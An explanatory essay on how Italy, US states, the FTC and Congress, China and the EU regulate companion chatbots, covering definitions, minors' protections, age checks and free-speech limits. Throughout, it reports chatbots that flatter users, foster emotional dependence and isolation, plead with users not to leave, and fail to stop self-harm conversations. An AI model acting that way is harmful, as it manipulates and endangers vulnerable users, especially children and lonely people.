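In February 2023, long before most of this evidence existed, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of a working age check. Luka then removed erotic role-play worldwide, which distressed many customers. In May 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, attributes the fine to inadequate age verification, the lack of a sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and too little openness about how Luka used data, particularly children's.

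These all violate the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It has no specific rule against making a chatbot act jealous or hard to leave, so a company that checks ages and handles data properly could probably still sell a companion like xAI's Ani. American states and China have since written laws about the relationship between user and chatbot.

### New York and California

New York's law on companion chatbots, which keep up human-like relationships with users, was the first in the United States. It took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1702*. They must also look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users who show them to a crisis service. WSHU (2025) reported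 that the state attorney general enforces the law and that the fines help pay for suicide prevention.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) only requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Someone who opens an app called ChatGPT presumably knows it is a chatbot, so OpenAI may not have to give most adults this notice.

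The crisis rules apply to users of every age. An operator may not offer its chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of it. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, and the state will publish the data. A rising count could mean either more users in distress or better detection.

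If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and, at least every three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. It is unclear whether an operator "knows" that a user is a minor if its software has only estimated the user's age, as OpenAI's has done since January 2026.

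Unlike New York, California lets people sue. Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Suppose an operator never sends the required reminder to a 15-year-old who chats for four hours a night for 30 nights. Minimum damages would be $30,000 if a court counted each missed reminder as a violation, or $1,000 if it counted the whole month as one. The family would have to show that the missing reminders injured the child, which could be difficult.

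Children's advocates had wanted a stronger law. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said that after industry pressure the law was "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. His group preferred the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which Newsom vetoed the same day. That bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that it could amount to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots.

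### Twelve states by September 2026

Legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), but far fewer passed. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws in place on 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect by then. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

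All 12 laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors. These generally include providing tools for parents and taking reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying longer.

A referral alone may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times before his death. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon therefore require operators to do more when someone shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, operators must use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot responds to a person who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number.

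Washington has the strictest disclosure rule. Operators there must stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to a user of any age, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, which makes it harder for a company to say it didn't know a user's age. It also limits chatbots' claims to be licensed professionals, including therapists, lawyers and dietitians. Its attorney general proposed detailed rules in August.

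Connecticut took an approach similar to the one Newsom had vetoed. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, or of offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. This standard is much harder to meet than a requirement to take reasonable measures, because a language model has some chance of producing nearly any output. OpenAI has published how often its models break its own rules for under-18s, so it would struggle to argue that a similar failure was unforeseeable if Connecticut's rules covered it.

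### Stricter rules for minors in autumn 2026

California and New York soon went beyond their first laws. Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, operators must establish users' age brackets, assess the risks of a new chatbot before releasing it, and submit to independent audits. By default, a child's account has time limits, no notifications and limited memory of past conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

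Adam's Law also addresses attachment directly, requiring operators to take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and manipulative replies that foster reliance and isolate a child from friends and family. Families can sue over violations. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens with similar rules three weeks earlier, so the law would partly require its competitors to catch up.

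New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that a chatbot may not have when it talks to a minor. They include:

- suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
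- flattering the user
- asking about the user's emotions without being prompted
- using personal or health information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before
- encouraging secrecy or isolation.

California requires reasonable measures against flattery, while New York prohibits the flattery itself, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. An operator may offer the listed features only to users it has verified are adults, and a user's own claim to be over 18 does not count as verification. All other users, including those whose age is unknown, get the children's version.

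Taken literally, the rule on memory would stop a chatbot from using a 14-year-old's nut allergy, mentioned last week, when it suggests a recipe today. It might also stop the chatbot from taking into account that the same child talked about suicide on Monday, which is the kind of warning OpenAI designed its safety summaries to carry forward. The text has no exception for safety, but the attorney general can write regulations and may resolve the problem.

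Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that several categories in the law are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot tutor that tells a child "great work" on a good essay might count as flattering her. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered opposition from technology and business groups by saying that legislators had to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

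### Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot

Whether these duties apply to general-purpose chatbots depends on how the laws word their definitions. Most people in Kirk and colleagues' survey who used AI for company used general-purpose chatbots, so a law limited to apps like Replika would miss them. The definitions would determine, for example, whether a law covers ChatGPT when a woman writes spreadsheets with it at work and tells it about her divorce in the evening.

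Whether New York's first law covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's design. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. ChatGPT's stored memory meets the first condition, and the woman's evening conversations meet the third. It is doubtful that ChatGPT meets the second, since a question about how she is sleeping may be a reply to what she wrote. OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT is exempt because the company primarily designs and markets it for efficiency, research or technical assistance. ChatGPT's Friendly style and warmth settings weaken that argument, but it is still reasonable.

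California's SB 243 instead defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do. It applies to a chatbot with human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls this definition slightly broader than New York's because it doesn't require memory or unsolicited prompts. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it, unless an exemption applies.

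The exemption for productivity tools covers only a bot that is "used only" for such purposes, so the woman's evening use of ChatGPT puts it outside the exemption. OpenAI might reply that a bot "capable of meeting" social needs must do more than be pleasant to talk to. However, the company has estimated how many users show signs of heightened attachment, and it prepared ChatGPT for romantic advances. The more natural reading is that the law covers ChatGPT, which CalMatters (2025) named as an example.

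Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a definition that covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which ChatGPT does on any subject. These laws exempt business uses and other narrow functions, but the general version of ChatGPT does not fit easily into those exemptions. New York's second law is similarly broad, covering any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. Its exemptions for customer service and technical help apply only if the chatbot can't discuss anything else.

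| Law | What brings a chatbot under it | ChatGPT for spreadsheets and confiding |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Design to simulate a relationship | Doubtful |
| California, SB 243 | Ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably yes |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, 2026 | Simulating human conversation | Almost certainly yes |
| New York, 2026 | Ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language | Yes |

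The broad definitions suit the way people come to confide in assistants. Adam Raine began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and if a rule had applied only once it became his confidant, someone would have had to notice the change. However, broad definitions also impose the same duties on chatbots that nobody has ever confided in. That is a small burden when the duty is to display a hotline number, but New York's list of unsafe features would also restrict a homework helper that remembers a pupil's dyslexia. A broad definition therefore works best with modest duties, or with duties that begin when a conversation turns personal.

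### Google's part in the state bills

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a law that Oregon had just passed. All six bills had nearly the same structure as Oregon's law, but with changes that helped companies. Five exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have kept some of Google's and Meta's most popular chatbots outside the rules, even though a lonely teenager can confide in Meta AI as easily inside another Meta app as in a separate one.

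The bills also limited lawsuits. In the strictest versions, only the attorney general could enforce the rules, and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition pointed out that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to do so. Duties towards minors applied only when the company had strong grounds to know a user's age. Arizona's bill limited these duties to account holders, so it would not have protected children who used a chatbot without an account.

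Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reported in its newsletter *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that parents and advocates allege Google lobbyists wrote the Colorado bill. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about its role or the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI among its members, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

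Similar wording in bills from six states suggests coordination, but legislators also copy one another, and all of these bills resembled Oregon's. Google is on record supporting the bills and suggesting amendments, but the claim that it wrote them remains an allegation. Legislators could still change the bills after March. Colorado's final law has one of the broadest definitions and requires companies to estimate users' ages, which addresses one of the critics' main complaints.

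In its proposals for a federal law, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google calls for disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards for minors, and "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm. Several states already require most of these measures.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, received a complaint about Replika in January 2025. Three organisations accused its maker, Luka, of faking testimonials and exploiting vulnerable users to sell upgrades, according to Mills. In September the commission opened an inquiry into the risks of chatbots for children. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots and make money from them, but such orders do not accuse a company of breaking the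 law. States have since acted more forcefully, and eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Levy reported.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills. On 30 July 2026, Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Jon Husted, a Republican, introduced one that would require safeguards for parents and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticized another bill, the CHATBOT Act, arguing that families differ in how they want to supervise their children (Mullin, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, 2026). At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

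Congress could also override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. President Donald Trump signed an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal state laws, and it exempted child safety from the federal override it recommended to Congress. State laws on minors are therefore at less risk than other state AI laws, although rules that also protect adults may not fit the exemption.

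Companies would prefer one national rule to a dozen different ones, and ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) also objects to a patchwork of state laws. Such a patchwork does burden a small developer that has to apply four definitions of the same product. But Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that passing something "mediocre or weak" and then overriding the states was a "nonstarter".

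### China's rules on human-like interaction

China has gone further than the American states in protecting adults. Five government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets them out article by article.

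Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships, whatever the user's age. If someone shows signs of dependence, the service must display reminders that its content comes from AI, and a notice after every two consecutive hours of use. A provider that detects suicidal intent must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also stop the interaction promptly when a user asks to leave, and give notice before closing a service. The article on closures does not cover changes to a companion, such as those Replika made without notice in 2023.

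The measures ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services, and every minor must use a special mode with time limits. The measures also prohibit content that harms the state's image or violates "socialist core values", so they serve political control as well as users' health.

China's final rules are narrower than the draft, which covered services that simulate human personality "and/or" engage in emotional interaction, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The final rules cover only services that engage in ongoing emotional interaction, and they exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions. A general-purpose assistant could claim these exclusions until its users start confiding in it, and New York's first law has the same problem with changes in use. Adding companion features to an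 existing service, however, requires a safety assessment under the Chinese rules.

The measures also probably don't cover providers abroad, so they wouldn't protect women in China who use a virtual private network to reach a ChatGPT boyfriend like DAN.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, which is negligible for a large company. The authorities' power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat, and several Chinese companies closed their companion services when the rules took effect.

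### The EU's rules on disclosure and manipulation

The EU's AI Act has no category for companion chatbots, but two of its articles apply to them. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, so ChatGPT may need no extra notice in most conversations, as in California.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act could matter more. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A companion chatbot that sent pleading messages when a user tried to leave, and so got him to spend his savings, might well be banned. Ordinary warmth probably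 would not be, even if it slightly increased loneliness, because the average effects on loneliness in the trials so far are small and a regulator would struggle to call them significant harm. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, though a regulator might argue that severe isolation is a social situation.

The possible penalties are much larger than China's, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

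### Free speech and age checks

The most serious legal objection to some of these laws in the United States is that they restrict speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. New York's ban on chatbots giving minors personal opinions looks vulnerable to the same reasoning, since it prohibits speech based on its content. Rules that require a factual notice or a crisis protocol are easier to defend. Supporters of regulation reply that software is not a speaker. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from a privacy group, treats chatbots as "products, not people" and compares a harmful one to a charger that starts a fire.

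The comparison works well for a missing age check but less well for an opinion about a poem. In Megan Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, and no higher court has settled the question. New York's legislators included a clause that keeps the rest of their law in force if a court strikes down one part.

Protecting minors also requires identifying them. Bagchi argued that there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive", and ITIF contends that age verification and bans cut children off from a technology's benefits without addressing its risks. To limit the intrusion, New York requires operators to offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the information immediately after the check. California's Adam's Law relies on an age-bracket signal from the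 user's device or app store, so that each chatbot company doesn't have to collect documents.

These measures reduce the loss of privacy but can't remove it. The alternative is to have duties begin only when a company knows that a user is a child, but that gives the company a reason not to find out. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The ruling helps states defend age checks for sexual role-play more than it helps them defend a rule about flattery.

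### Isolated users and reminders

Teenagers with nobody else to talk to could lose some support under New York's second law. It bars chatbots from asking them unprompted questions about their feelings, even when they have sounded low, and from using what they said the day before. Most of the laws don't restrict adults' companions, and crisis referrals remain for everyone, but a referral is little use to someone who is merely lonely. The longer trials found no lasting relief from chatbots on average, which suggests that most people would lose little. However, none of those trials concentrated on isolated teenagers, so legislators are guessing how the restrictions will affect the group they most want to protect.

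Many of the laws rely on reminders that the user is talking to a machine. There is good reason to doubt that these reminders do much to prevent attachment, because Lisa Li, Ayrin and Weizenbaum's users all felt close to a chatbot they knew was a program.

Reminders every three hours could also miss heavy users. Ayrin's usual 20 hours a week on ChatGPT average just under three hours a day, so she would not have seen a reminder even if she had used it in a single sitting each day. If New York's first law covered ChatGPT, she would have seen its daily opening notice.

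Reminders could still help someone who has lost track of the fact that they are talking to a machine, such as a young child or a person who is starting to believe that the chatbot is conscious and in love with them. But a message that nobody is there may be painful to a grieving person. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse afterwards, though the experiment varied the chatbot's whole manner and did not test reminders. From July 2027, California will collect figures on how often chatbots refer people to crisis services, but it does not require operators to report whether anyone who saw a reminder closed the app.
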